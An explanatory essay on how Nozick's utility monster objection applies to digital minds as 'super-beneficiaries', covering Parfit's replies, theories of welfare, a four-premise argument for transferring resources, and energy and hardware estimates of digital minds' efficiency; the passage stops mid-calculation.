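# Digital super-beneficiaries and the utility monster objection

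## Nozick's utility monster and its digital version

A utility monster is an imagined being that gains far more welfare from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the moral theory that we ought to bring about the greatest total welfare. If such a being existed, utilitarianism would seem to require us to give it all our resources and even sacrifice our lives to it.

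Nozick was writing about people and animals, but the case also applies to computers. A digital mind is a computer system that has experiences or otherwise has a welfare of its own. Such a mind might get much more welfare than a human can from the same amount of energy, hardware or money. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* what would follow for humans if it did.

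### Nozick's passage

The utility monster takes up two sentences of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Just before them, Nozick describes utilitarianism using a grid. Each row is a policy, each column is an individual, and each entry is the utility (net pleasure or happiness) that the individual would get from the policy. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the policy with the highest total. Combining different individuals' gains and losses into one total or ranking is called aggregation. Every column counts equally, whether it belongs to a person or a cow.

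Suppose two people and a monster have three apples to divide. An apple is worth 1 unit to a person and 100 to the monster, however many the monster has already eaten.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Monster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apple each | 1 | 1 | 100 | 102 |
| All three to the monster | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The second row has the highest total, and it still would if going without an apple seriously harmed Ann and Ben. If each of them lost 60 units instead of 1, they would lose 120 units together, while the monster would gain 200 from its two extra apples.

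Nozick's utility monsters get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". He found it unacceptable that utilitarians should want us all "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Later writers often misquote the first phrase, which appears on page 41 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* changes "gains in utility" to "gains of utility", and Shulman and Bostrom change it to "sums of utility". An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2022) quotes it correctly. "Sums" is the more misleading error because it suggests a being that is already very well off, while the argument depends on how much the monster would gain from additional resources.

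The utility monster undermines the reply utilitarians normally give to the complaint that they care about totals and ignore who gets what. They answer that sharing things out tends to raise the total anyway, as the philosopher Derek Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the monster's case, the total rises as the shares become more unequal.

Beyond the unequal shares, Nozick had a more basic objection to offsetting one person's losses with another's gains. A person may accept pain at the dentist now for less pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. But society, he argued, consists only of separate people, each with one life, so sacrificing one of them for a larger total uses that person for somebody else's benefit. He concluded that there are "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person however large the gain to others.

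Chappell separates several complaints that readers tend to feel all at once. Many other examples also suggest that utilitarianism asks too much of us or allows violations of rights. The utility monster adds the apparent absurdity of letting one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

Nozick also considered a view on which side constraints protect humans while utilitarianism governs the treatment of animals. He noted that people might then be in the monster's position, as "utility devourers" who always gain more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses. He thought this made animals too subordinate to people.

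### Parfit's crowd

Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine the monster. He described a world in which several billion people live on starvation rations and one being gets everything else. A small fraction of that being's wealth would relieve all the misery. For this division to still produce the greatest total utility, the monster's life must be millions of times as good as the best life we know. Parfit asked his readers to think of the luckiest person they knew, and then of a life a million times as much worth living. The gap would resemble the one between us and an oyster, if oysters are conscious at all.

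Parfit called the utility monster a "deep impossibility", meaning that its existence would require a major change in the laws of nature. He added that if we really could imagine it, it would look like a god, and we might begin to doubt our right to equality with it. In 1984 he still gave the example some force as a partial test of moral principles, but in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) says the monster is not a good objection because we cannot test a principle on a case that we cannot even imagine.

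A large enough population can have the same effect as a single utility monster. Parfit compared A, a population of ten billion people with excellent lives, with Z, an enormous population whose members have lives barely worth living. The people in Z never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". If Z is large enough, it contains more total happiness than A, so anyone who cares only about the total must prefer Z. Parfit named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion and described Z as "another Utility Monster". Z is easier to imagine than Nozick's monster, because we can imagine a drab life and a very large number of them. We lack the resources to create Z, but Parfit counted that as a merely technical obstacle.

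Digital minds might avoid both obstacles. Human biology limits how happy humans can be, but a mind built from scratch need not have the same limit. Adding another mind might also come to take far fewer resources. In that case, a large population of digital minds would not have to live lives barely worth living, and each might be as well off as a happy human.

The digital case has two versions. In the single-mind case, one digital mind gains vastly more welfare from some resources than one human could. In the many-minds case, the same resources support many digital minds, each perhaps no better off than a happy human. For example, the electricity that would give one human 1 unit of welfare might give one digital mind 100 units, or give 100 digital minds 1 unit each. A utilitarian would count 100 units in total either way.

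Other people have reason to treat the single-mind and many-minds cases differently. The absurdity Chappell describes, of one individual set against the world, arises only in the single-mind case, since humans may be the small minority in the many-minds case. Parfit's worry about imagination also applies only to the single-mind case. Conversely, someone who thinks that adding happy people does not improve the world will have doubts about the many-minds case but not, for that reason, about the single-mind case.

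Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), complains that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the collective benefits of mass-produced minds with the powers of individual ones. The complaint has some merit. Their abstract does distinguish the two, but they go on to define a super-beneficiary as "a being", singular, and then list the speed at which software can copy itself first among the ways of becoming one. Fast copying makes a group of minds better at turning resources into welfare without making any single mind better at it.

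### What the welfare would consist of

Saying that one being gets more welfare than another requires an account of what welfare is. That account determines the numbers in Nozick's grid before anyone adds them up. Parfit sorted accounts of welfare into three kinds.

Hedonistic theories hold that what is best for someone is whatever makes their life happiest. Parfit denied that pleasures share a common feeling, since quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy feel nothing alike. He thought pleasures are alike in that we want them while we are having them. He borrowed the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On Parfit's version of hedonism, thinking in torment was the better state for Freud. On any of these theories, a digital mind gains only if it has experiences, and the length and intensity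 of its pleasures determine how much it gains.

Desire-fulfilment theories measure how well a person's life goes by how far the person gets what he or she wants. Suppose I meet a sick stranger, hope he recovers and then forget him. His cure years later does not make my life go better, so Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's own life. He also thought it better to consult preferences about one's life as a whole than to add up satisfied desires one by one. Imagine a drug that gives you a very strong desire for another dose every morning, and that you always have a dose to hand. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction has improved your life enormously, which Parfit found implausible.

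The difference matters for digital minds because a designer could give one wants that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as the wish that someone press a certain red button. The mind would do very well on the version that adds up satisfied wants, but on Parfit's preferred version it would do well only if it also wanted that sort of life. Shulman and Bostrom think that a digital mind could probably meet such extra conditions. They also note that we can attribute preferences to a machine without first settling whether it is conscious.

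Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, moral goodness, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include deception and the loss of liberty. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Desire theorists may have to say that this life is best for him, even if he could have done important mathematics, but objective list theorists need not. On an objective list theory, a mind that lives for its red button would fare badly, while a mind with superhuman knowledge and achievements might fare very well.

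### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

In an early draft, Shulman and Bostrom wrote of digital "utility monsters". They later dropped the phrase as pejorative and replaced it with two terms. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than a human's even when they are no stronger.

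The philosopher Shelly Kagan supplied the main model for the second term. On his view, as Shulman and Bostrom report it, the moral weight of an interest depends on its holder's status, which comes in degrees according to psychological capacities. If a human has status 1 and a digital mind has status 3, for example, a headache counts three times as much when the digital mind has it, even though both suffer equally. Many philosophers reject this possibility because they think humans already have full moral status and nothing can exceed it. Kagan replies that if mental capacities confer status, those capacities could be greater than ours.

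A few pages after introducing the utility monster, Nozick asked whether humans might hold a middle moral rank, where it is wrong to sacrifice them for each other or for animals but permissible to sacrifice them for higher beings. He observed that as long as humans have not met such beings, this view and an absolute ban on sacrificing people give the same verdict in every situation people have faced. Our ordinary judgments therefore cannot show which of the two views we hold.

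Nozick's monster is closest to a super-beneficiary, and Shulman and Bostrom build their case mainly on super-beneficiaries. They need to assume only that digital minds could have a moral status at least equal to ours.

### The argument step by step

The case for handing resources over to digital minds has four premises.

1. Some digital minds have moral status, so that their welfare matters in its own right.
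2. These minds turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do.
3. Resources should go where they produce the most welfare.
4. No right, and no special tie between humans, overrides premise 3.
5. Therefore the resources should go to the digital minds.

Total utilitarians accept all four premises. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view and assuming everyone complies, we ought to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

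Those who think no computer could have interests of its own deny premise 1. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed machine could be conscious, and the moral dispute begins only if one accepts something like this assumption.

Premise 2 is partly an engineering claim, but much of it is philosophical. Chappell finds it plausible that one being's welfare has an upper limit, in which case no single mind could gain enough to outweigh great harm to a great many people. That would defeat the premise for a single mind but not for many minds, where the doubts concern how to count them. Shulman and Bostrom concede that an exact copy of a mind might be another instance of the same person rather than a new person. The premise also has to hold at the margin, and a digital mind that is cheap to keep happy may gain little from an extra dollar.

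Parfit quotes a writer named Mackay who put premise 3 bluntly. Mackay wrote that justice will pick the beings with "the maximum efficiency at converting resources into happiness", just as an engineer picks the most efficient boilers for turning coal into steam. Several groups reject this premise. Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, so a large benefit to a blissful machine may count for less than a small one to a hungry human. Chappell suspects that this intuition explains most of the force of Nozick's example, since our verdict seems to change if the monster starts out in agony. Egalitarians give weight to how equally people fare. Some contractarians, who derive morality from the terms on which parties would agree to cooperate, would tie each side's share to its bargaining power.

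Nozick's objection targets premise 4. A defender of rights can agree that the monster would gain more from my apple than I would and still deny that anyone may take it from me. Many deontologists, who believe in duties and prohibitions that do not depend on total welfare, would praise me for giving the apple away but forbid others to seize it. Other critics of premise 4 appeal to loyalty. States spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and perhaps a species may likewise favour its own members. Shulman and Bostrom answer that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups, and that a digital colleague may be socially closer to us than a stranger on another continent.

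Rejecting premise 3 or 4 does not solve the practical problem, especially in the many-minds case. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds, which multiply quickly, qualify on the same terms as humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the payment would have to shrink until humans could no longer live on it. Equal treatment and a fast-growing population are enough to cause this, even if nobody maximises welfare or violates a right to property.

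### Creating such minds and sharing with them

The argument assumes that the digital minds already exist. Whether anyone should build them is a separate question. Those who think that good new lives make the world better may see great value in a future full of super-beneficiaries. Others agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to if their arrival would harm people who already exist. The philosopher Nicholas Agar counts the strong claims that superior beings would have on us as a reason not to create them.

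Once the minds exist, Narveson's slogan offers no protection. They are then among the people whom morality tells us to make happy.

The two questions are easiest to separate for a single mind, which can receive more resources without anyone new coming into existence. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind could spend extra money on running faster and so fit more years of experience into one calendar year, which would benefit someone already alive. With many minds, extra hardware may keep existing minds running or start new ones, and only the first use helps anyone who already has a claim to the hardware.

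## Why digital minds might gain more welfare from the same resources

Premise 2 of the argument is that digital minds turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways this could happen. Some are close to how software already works, and others are guesses about minds nobody has built. The premise does not require all nine, and Shulman and Bostrom think that having so many makes it more likely that at least one will happen.

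A simple product helps to see where each path makes a difference. Take as the unit of resources whatever keeps one human going for a month. The welfare it produces is proportional to

N × s × a × w

- N is the number of minds that the resources support.
- s is the number of subjective hours per clock hour. Subjective time is time as a mind lives through it.
- a is the share of hours that the mind spends awake.
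- w is the average welfare in a waking subjective hour.

For a human, N and s are 1, a is about two thirds, and we can set w to 1. Fast copying and a low cost of living would raise N, and subjective speed would raise s. Most of the other paths would raise w.

Because the factors multiply, a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. Pleasures ten times as intense produce no more welfare from the same resources if the mind that has them takes ten times the resources to run. The nine paths are therefore less independent than they look in a list, since high enough resource use could cancel the gain from any of the others.

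The last factor can also be negative, and then the other three multiply suffering. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin raise the possibility in *Digital Minds* that the treatment of digital minds during training largely determines their welfare, because training an AI system takes so much computing. If so, a pleasant life after training would do little to raise their average welfare.

### More minds and more time

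Copying is the least speculative way digital minds might gain more welfare. Anyone with the hardware can duplicate a program quickly and exactly, while a human takes nine months to gestate and many years to grow up. A digital population could therefore grow as much in part of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. This applies on any theory of welfare, provided that extra lives add to the total and that a copy counts as a new individual, which some philosophers doubt.

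Copying also makes minds easy to replace. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that economic pressure could lead operators to frequently delete "obsolete" minds in favour of newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. Many digital minds might then be psychologically adult but very young, and soon to be deleted. If death is bad in itself, and not only because of the life it cuts off, such a population would suffer more of that harm per year of life than humans do.

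A low cost of living is also compatible with any theory of welfare. A digital mind needs hardware, electricity and cooling instead of the food, housing, transport and medicine that humans need. Its comforts can be virtual, and a large virtual house can cost little more than a small one. It does not age or catch infections. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a year of good life will probably become far cheaper for a humanlike digital mind than for a human. Much of the case depends on this forecast about hardware prices.

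Computer chips run at billions of cycles per second, millions of times the rate at which human neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, given enough hardware. A mind running a thousand times faster than ours would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

Speed matters most on hedonistic theories, if a pleasure's value depends on how long it lasts for the one who feels it, which is disputed. It matters less if welfare consists in getting what one wants from the outside world. If a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's wants a friend to recover from an illness, the friend recovers no sooner, and the wait is a thousand times as long in the mind's subjective time.

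### Better hours

Human pleasures have built-in limits. Food stops being enjoyable once we are full, and repetition brings boredom and tolerance. The pleasure of high status is scarce because not everyone can rank above everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom explain these limits by evolution, which shaped pleasure and pain to promote reproduction rather than happiness. A designer could leave out many of these limits so that a digital mind spends more of its time in good states, which they call hedonic skew.

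This path requires a theory on which pleasure is at least part of welfare, and a machine that feels something. It is less speculative than a path that relies on more intense pleasures, because it requires no feeling that humans lack. The gain is also limited by how good the best human state is. If the average human hour is worth 1 and the best is worth 10, a mind that spent all its time in the best human state would gain ten times as much per hour as we do. The ratio depends heavily on where we put zero. If the average human hour is worth only 0.1, the same mind gains a hundred times as much.

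Mathers doubts that a mind without satiation would function, because it might get stuck repeating one pleasure. On a hedonistic theory, that could still be an excellent life. The philosopher David Pearce thinks we could engineer biological minds to run on "gradients of bliss", where every state is pleasant but some are more pleasant than others. Differences between pleasures could also motivate a digital mind to move on to something else, much as discomfort motivates us now.

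Humans might also be engineered to gain more welfare from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be harder and riskier for us, since it might require brain surgery or elaborate drug treatment, and a radical change could destroy things about ourselves that we value. A newly created mind doesn't face that second risk because it has no earlier self to preserve.

Digital minds might gain more welfare from the same resources if they had a wider hedonic range, which is the span between the worst and best experiences a mind can have. A designer might extend this range beyond anything a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom support this possibility with an argument from evolution.

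1. The intensity of a pleasure or pain corresponds to how strongly it makes an animal act.
2. Natural selection therefore favours intensities that lead the animal to put in about as much effort as the stakes for its reproduction justify.
3. An animal can lose all its future reproduction within seconds, but it can gain only a little in the same time.
4. So we should expect the worst pains to be more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures.
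5. This imbalance comes from the dangers our ancestors faced, and a designed mind need not share it.

Some invented numbers illustrate step 3. Suppose an animal can expect four more offspring, and five seconds in a fire would prevent all of them. It loses 0.8 expected offspring per second in the fire. Suppose also that it would starve after missing ninety meals, so each meal secures a ninetieth of those four offspring, and that a meal takes twenty minutes. It gains about 0.00004 expected offspring per second of eating, so the stakes per second are roughly twenty thousand times as high in the fire. Mating also has much lower stakes than the fire, because one minute of it produces very few surviving offspring on average.

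The argument gives a reason to expect pain to be more intense than pleasure, but we can't infer from it how much more intense. Burning need not feel twenty thousand times as bad as eating feels good, because a pain only has to be strong enough to get the animal out of the fire, and extra agony after that brings no extra offspring. Reflexes also provide some of the protection, since we pull a hand off a hot stove before we feel the burn.

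If this argument succeeds, a designer could make pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively, that even more intense states might be possible. Some critics, including Mathers, doubt that maximum intensity can differ between minds. Mogensen and colleagues allow that digital minds could have more intense good and bad experiences than any animal, but add that few theories of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant are precise enough to apply to a machine. As a result, nobody could currently confirm that a digital mind was blissful.

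### Wants and achievements

On desire-fulfilment theories, digital minds could also gain more welfare from the same resources if they had desires that take almost no resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's simplest example is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Such a mind would be technically easy to design, so the main doubt is whether satisfying a desire like this adds to welfare at all.

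Even if this want counts, the mind gains nothing from an extra dollar once it has the electricity to keep running, because the stars are already there. Its average welfare per dollar may be enormous, but its marginal welfare, the gain from one more dollar, is zero. Someone with a dollar to give should therefore give it to a hungry human rather than to this mind. The money could still help start another mind with the same wish, so wants that are cheap to satisfy support the many-minds case much better than the single-mind case.

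A designer might instead try to make a mind's wants extremely strong. This is probably the most doubtful path, because it is unclear what it means for one mind to want something more than another does. The standard theory of choice measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences. Suppose Ann likes coffee best and water least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed cup of tea and a coin toss between coffee and water. We can give coffee, tea and water the values 1, 0.5 and 0, or 1,000, 500 and 0, and both scales predict the same choices. Ann's choices therefore cannot show which scale is right, or that she wants coffee more than Ben does.

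One way to compare the strength of preferences across minds is to put everyone on the same scale, for example by giving each agent's best outcome the value 1 and the worst 0. No mind can then have superhumanly strong preferences. Shulman and Bostrom object that this could give a thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. It also ignores the emotional signs by which we judge how much other people want something. Mathers replies that these objections are a reason to look for a better measure, but little reason to think digital minds would score higher on it.

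Under objective list theories, a digital mind might gain welfare in other ways. It could know far more than any human, pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation, and behave morally from its first day. It might also keep up more and deeper friendships for much longer. Superhuman knowledge and skill are among the less speculative parts of the case, but they support it only if such achievements make the machine's own life go better. Mathers points out that a good life may need a balance of different goods. A mind that maximises knowledge could end up with very little friendship.

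Some philosophers hold that welfare consists in flourishing, which means fulfilling one's nature or exercising one's characteristic capacities. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could flourish at least as much as humans. They say it is less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be, since a being that has fully realised its nature seems to have nothing further to gain.

### The size of a mind

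The last path concerns how large a mind should be. Larger minds use more resources but may also be capable of more welfare, so the best size depends on which grows faster as minds get larger.

Suppose we have enough resources to run a hundred minds of human size, each with 1 unit of welfare, for a total of 100. If welfare grows with the square root of the resources a mind uses, a mind that uses a hundredth as much has a tenth of the welfare. We could run ten thousand of these small minds, for a total of 1,000 units. If welfare grows with the square of the resources used, we would get the most welfare by using everything to run one giant mind, which would have 10,000 units. In general, smaller minds are more efficient if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, and larger minds are more efficient if it grows faster.

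Human-sized brains would produce the most welfare per unit of resources only if efficiency rose with size up to about our level and then fell. Shulman and Bostrom find that coincidence somewhat unlikely, though they accept that it would be less surprising if well-being were defined by reference to human experience. They add that even a brain of the ideal size might not have the ideal structure. A large part of our cortex processes detailed visual images, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people. A designer might leave out such parts and save the resources they use.

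This reasoning works with any theory of welfare that includes an account of how welfare varies with a mind's size, but no theory has an agreed account. If small minds are more efficient, insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humanity, which many people would take as evidence against this assumption. The safer conclusion is that we have no particular reason to think human minds are the most efficient size, not that digital minds of some other size would be far more efficient.

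### Putting numbers into the product

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That would give 120 months of digital life for one month of human life, so N is 120 for the digital minds and 1 for the human. They offer these figures as an illustration, not an estimate of the true ratio.

Digital minds might also need no sleep. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman describes AI workers that work all 8,760 hours of the year without sleep, leisure or retirement. All of the extra working hours add to economic output, but a welfare comparison should count only the hours gained from not sleeping, because a human's evenings off may be the best hours of the day. A person who sleeps eight hours a day is awake for sixteen, so never sleeping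 multiplies the ratio by at most 24/16, or 1.5, raising it from 120 to 180.

Faster minds need more hardware, so this figure should not simply be multiplied by a large number for speed. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about software copies of human brains, or "ems", the economist Robin Hanson argues that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

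A brain consists of many slow parts working at the same time. An electronic circuit is much faster than a neuron, so one circuit can simulate many neurons in turn. It can simulate a large group of neurons at human speed or a smaller group at a higher speed. A mind needs the same number of operations per subjective second at either speed. If the hardware performs C operations per second and each mind needs c operations per subjective second, the hardware can run N minds at s times human speed, where N × s = C/c. Running the minds faster therefore means running fewer of them on the same hardware.

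The table shows what happens if we speed up the digital minds a thousandfold.

| Case | N | s | a | w | Product | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Digital minds at human speed | 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 120 | 180 |
| 1,000 times faster, with the extra hardware paid for | 0.12 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 120 | 180 |
| 1,000 times faster, with the extra hardware left out | 120 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 120,000 | 180,000 |

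The bottom row is wrong because it counts the same hardware twice. In the row above it, an N of 0.12 means the human's monthly budget keeps one fast mind running for 12% of the month, or about three and a half days, during which the mind lives through about ten years. At human speed, the same budget would have given ten minds one year each, so running a mind faster concentrates the welfare in a single life without increasing the total.

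Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson on this point in a footnote, and it is compatible with their claim that a digital mind could spend extra money on running faster, which a human cannot do. Because a rich digital mind can buy speed, the case for many minds can also be made for a single mind.

The cost of running a digital mind rises less than in proportion to its speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* notes that a mind running twice as fast needs twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory. Suppose a mind at human speed costs 1 unit, half of it for memory. Two such minds cost 2 units, while one mind at double speed costs 1.5 units for the same amount of subjective time. In this example, the saving can never exceed a factor of 2, however fast the mind runs.

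The rule also fails at very high speeds. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book, Hanson looks for the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. Signals on a circuit board travel between one million and 300 million times faster than signals in nerve fibres. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and a program that simulated that reaction in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits would run about a million times faster. Hanson concludes that a speedup of a million is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough. Otherwise, the top cheap speed is lower, and above it each subjective hour costs more than at human speed.

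We might also count factors other than speed twice. Shulman and Bostrom compare the costs of "quality-adjusted" life years, which already take into account how good a year is. If the figure of 120 means 120 quality-adjusted months, we should not multiply it again by a higher w for freedom from illness. Similarly, if w is an average over the whole day, it already includes sleep, so we should drop the factor of 1.5.

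### Outnumbering humans and using resources well

Mathers objects to the argument from fast copying partly because a group is not an individual. Mathers also argues that fast copying does not show that even the group gets more welfare from each unit of resources, though digital minds that greatly outnumber humans will probably have more total welfare.

Suppose there are 100 billion digital minds and 8 billion humans, all equally happy. Each digital mind uses 10,000 watts and each human 2,500. The digital minds have 12.5 times as much welfare in total but use 50 times as much energy, so humans get four times as much welfare per watt. If extra energy could support more equally happy people at 2,500 watts each, anyone who wanted to maximise welfare would give the next watt to humans.

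The best reply is that copying can also save resources. Raising a human adult takes years of food, care and teaching. Training a digital mind may also be very expensive, but its developer pays for the training only once, and every copy starts out trained. If training costs $1 billion and there are a million copies, each copy's share is $1,000. This lowers the full cost of a life and so makes N larger, but it only partly answers the objection because it doesn't reduce the cost of running each copy.

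The number of digital minds also matters for some moral claims, such as a claim to an equal basic income or an equal vote, regardless of how efficiently each mind turns resources into welfare. Mathers's objection does not affect those claims, but it shows that premise 2 does not follow from a large population.

Forecasts of digital populations have the same limitation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) finds that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. It defines them by visible traits such as stable goals, personality and intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Shiller also explains that the answer depends on whether we count individuals, computing work or welfare. A single model on one cluster of chips might serve as a hundred people's virtual friends, and it is unclear whether that is one digital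 mind or a hundred. A virtual friend that runs only during an hour's conversation each day is also active for much less time than a human is awake.

### The cost of a digital life

Mathers also objects that Shulman and Bostrom call cheap digital subsistence "plausible" but give little argument for it and cite no source. They seem to rely on the long decline in the price of computing. Mathers regards cheap digital subsistence as a common assumption in speculation about the future and suggests that someone should check the evidence.

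Shulman argues in his interview with 80,000 Hours that humanlike thought is physically possible on about 20 watts, because the human brain runs on that much. The whole body uses about 100. Capturing 5 to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could provide about a million watts for each living person, enough to run 50,000 brain-equivalents per person if computers became as efficient as brains.

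Current hardware is far less energy-efficient than the brain. Sharma's preprint *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10¹⁶ operations per second as a central estimate for the brain, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and assumes that real AI workloads get about 10¹² operations from each joule of energy. On the central estimate, AI hardware would need about 10,000 watts to match the brain's computation.

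| Use of energy | Watts |
|---|---|
| Human brain | about 20 |
| Human body | about 100 |
| One Nvidia B200 AI chip (2024) | about 1,000 |
| One Nvidia R200 AI chip (2026) | about 1,800 to 2,300 |
| All human energy use, per person | about 2,500 |
| AI hardware for one brain-equivalent | about 10,000 (1,000 to 100,000) |

On the central figures, a brain-equivalent on today's hardware uses 500 times as much energy as a brain and four times a person's total energy use. N would therefore be about a quarter, compared with 120 in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration. At the low end of the range, N would be 2.5.

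If a human's energy budget is the 2,500 watts that the average person uses, including heating, transport and industry, then the illustration's N of 120 digital minds per human leaves about 21 watts for each, almost exactly the power a human brain uses. If the budget covers only the 100 watts that a human body uses, N falls to 5 for digital minds as efficient as a brain. The larger ratio also counts the energy humans use for industry but omits the energy used to build the digital minds' chips and power stations.

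Progress towards that efficiency is uneven. According to Sharma, the R200 does not perform more operations per joule than the B200, because its power consumption rose along with its speed. The maker's claimed efficiency gains come mainly from moving data less in large systems. The maker's peak figures for the B200, which use very low-precision arithmetic, come close to the low end of Sharma's range for the brain, but performance on real workloads is well below the peak.

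The price of hardware looks more favourable at first. Shulman says that an Nvidia H100, an earlier AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as a brain. Over five years, that is $6,000 a year before electricity, which is less than most people in rich countries live on. But the chip has much less memory than a brain. Shulman's solution is to spread one large model across the memory of a thousand chips and run it thousands of times as often as a brain would run. The cost per subjective year stays low only if one mind runs very fast or many near-copies share the same memory. A thousand minds with different memories would need much more memory. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that memory and the connections between chips now limit large brain simulations more than processing power does.

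All these comparisons depend on how many operations we think a brain performs. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, warns that we can get any energy requirement we like by choosing this number. The estimates he discusses range from 10¹³ operations per second to 10²⁵, which he once used as a cautious estimate. At Sharma's efficiency, a brain-equivalent would run on 10 watts at the lowest estimate and need half of all the energy humanity uses at the highest.

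The estimates differ because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity matters. Counting only the signals between neurons gives a low estimate, and including slower chemical processes gives a much higher one. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation must include. If welfare depends on details that take a lot of computation to simulate, a digital mind could need far more power than the brain's 20 watts.

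A digital mind could also need far fewer resources. Sandberg argues that a mind designed from scratch need not copy the brain's methods. A computer sorts a thousand items in microseconds, while a human needs about an hour because we have to use slow, general-purpose thinking. A designed mind might use similarly efficient methods for other mental tasks.

But Sandberg is discussing the energy needed to perform a task, and premise 2 is about the energy needed to have a good life. If a computer can sort a list with a billionth of the energy I use, it doesn't follow that it can enjoy anything with a billionth of the energy I use. Sharma makes a related point about his own unit, which measures computing capacity, not the number of minds. To get from operations per joule to welfare per joule, we would need to know which computations produce welfare and how much, and we can't learn that by measuring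 a chip's power consumption.

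## Accepting that resources should go to whoever gains most

Some utilitarians accept all four premises and therefore the conclusion. They start from impartiality, the view that a happy year is worth the same whoever lives it. A human's claim to electricity then depends only on how much good it would do that human compared with someone else. Being human or having been here first doesn't strengthen the claim. On this view, a super-beneficiary is someone we can help a great deal with few resources, not a monster. The same reasoning supports sending money to a poor country because a dollar does more good there.

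Critics object that giving resources to whoever gains most treats people as containers for welfare. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell concedes that some versions of utilitarianism deserve this complaint. He offers an answer to its strongest form, which is that utilitarians treat each person's interests as interchangeable means to total welfare.

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, applies utilitarianism to insects, microbes and AI systems. He assumes that only pleasure is good in itself, that more of it in total is better, and that we ought to produce as much as possible. If a huge population of ants would have more pleasure in total than a small population of humans, we should bring about the ants, other things being equal. Sebo would rather accept this than give up any of his assumptions. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that we have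 reasons to distrust our reaction to this one. We have a stake in the answer, we favour our own species and the status quo, and we are bad at intuitively grasping the difference between large numbers.

These biases probably explain part of the reaction, but perhaps not all of it, because the reaction may persist even when no human stands to lose anything.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, hold that if certain common ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves far lower priority than it now gets. People who agree that this follows can still disagree about whether to accept the result or treat it as a reason to drop the principles, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no stand on that question.

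### What the highest total requires

How much humans would lose depends on how quickly welfare rises with resources. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) sorts utility monsters by this feature. The numbers below are the writer's own arithmetic and do not come from a published model.

Suppose welfare rises in a straight line for both parties. A human gets *a* units of welfare from each unit of resources, and a digital mind gets *b*. If there are *R* units to divide and the human receives *x* of them, the total is

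ax + b(R − x) = bR − (b − a)x

If *b* is larger than *a*, every unit given to the human lowers the total, so the human should get nothing. This is true whether the digital mind is 1% more efficient than the human or a million times more efficient.

Straight lines are unrealistic for humans, who gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. Suppose instead that the human's welfare is ln(x), the natural logarithm of x, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount. The digital mind's welfare is 1,000 ln(y). If x and y are shares that add up to 1, the total is highest when a little more would do equal good on either side:

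1/x = 1,000/(1 − x), so x = 1/1,001

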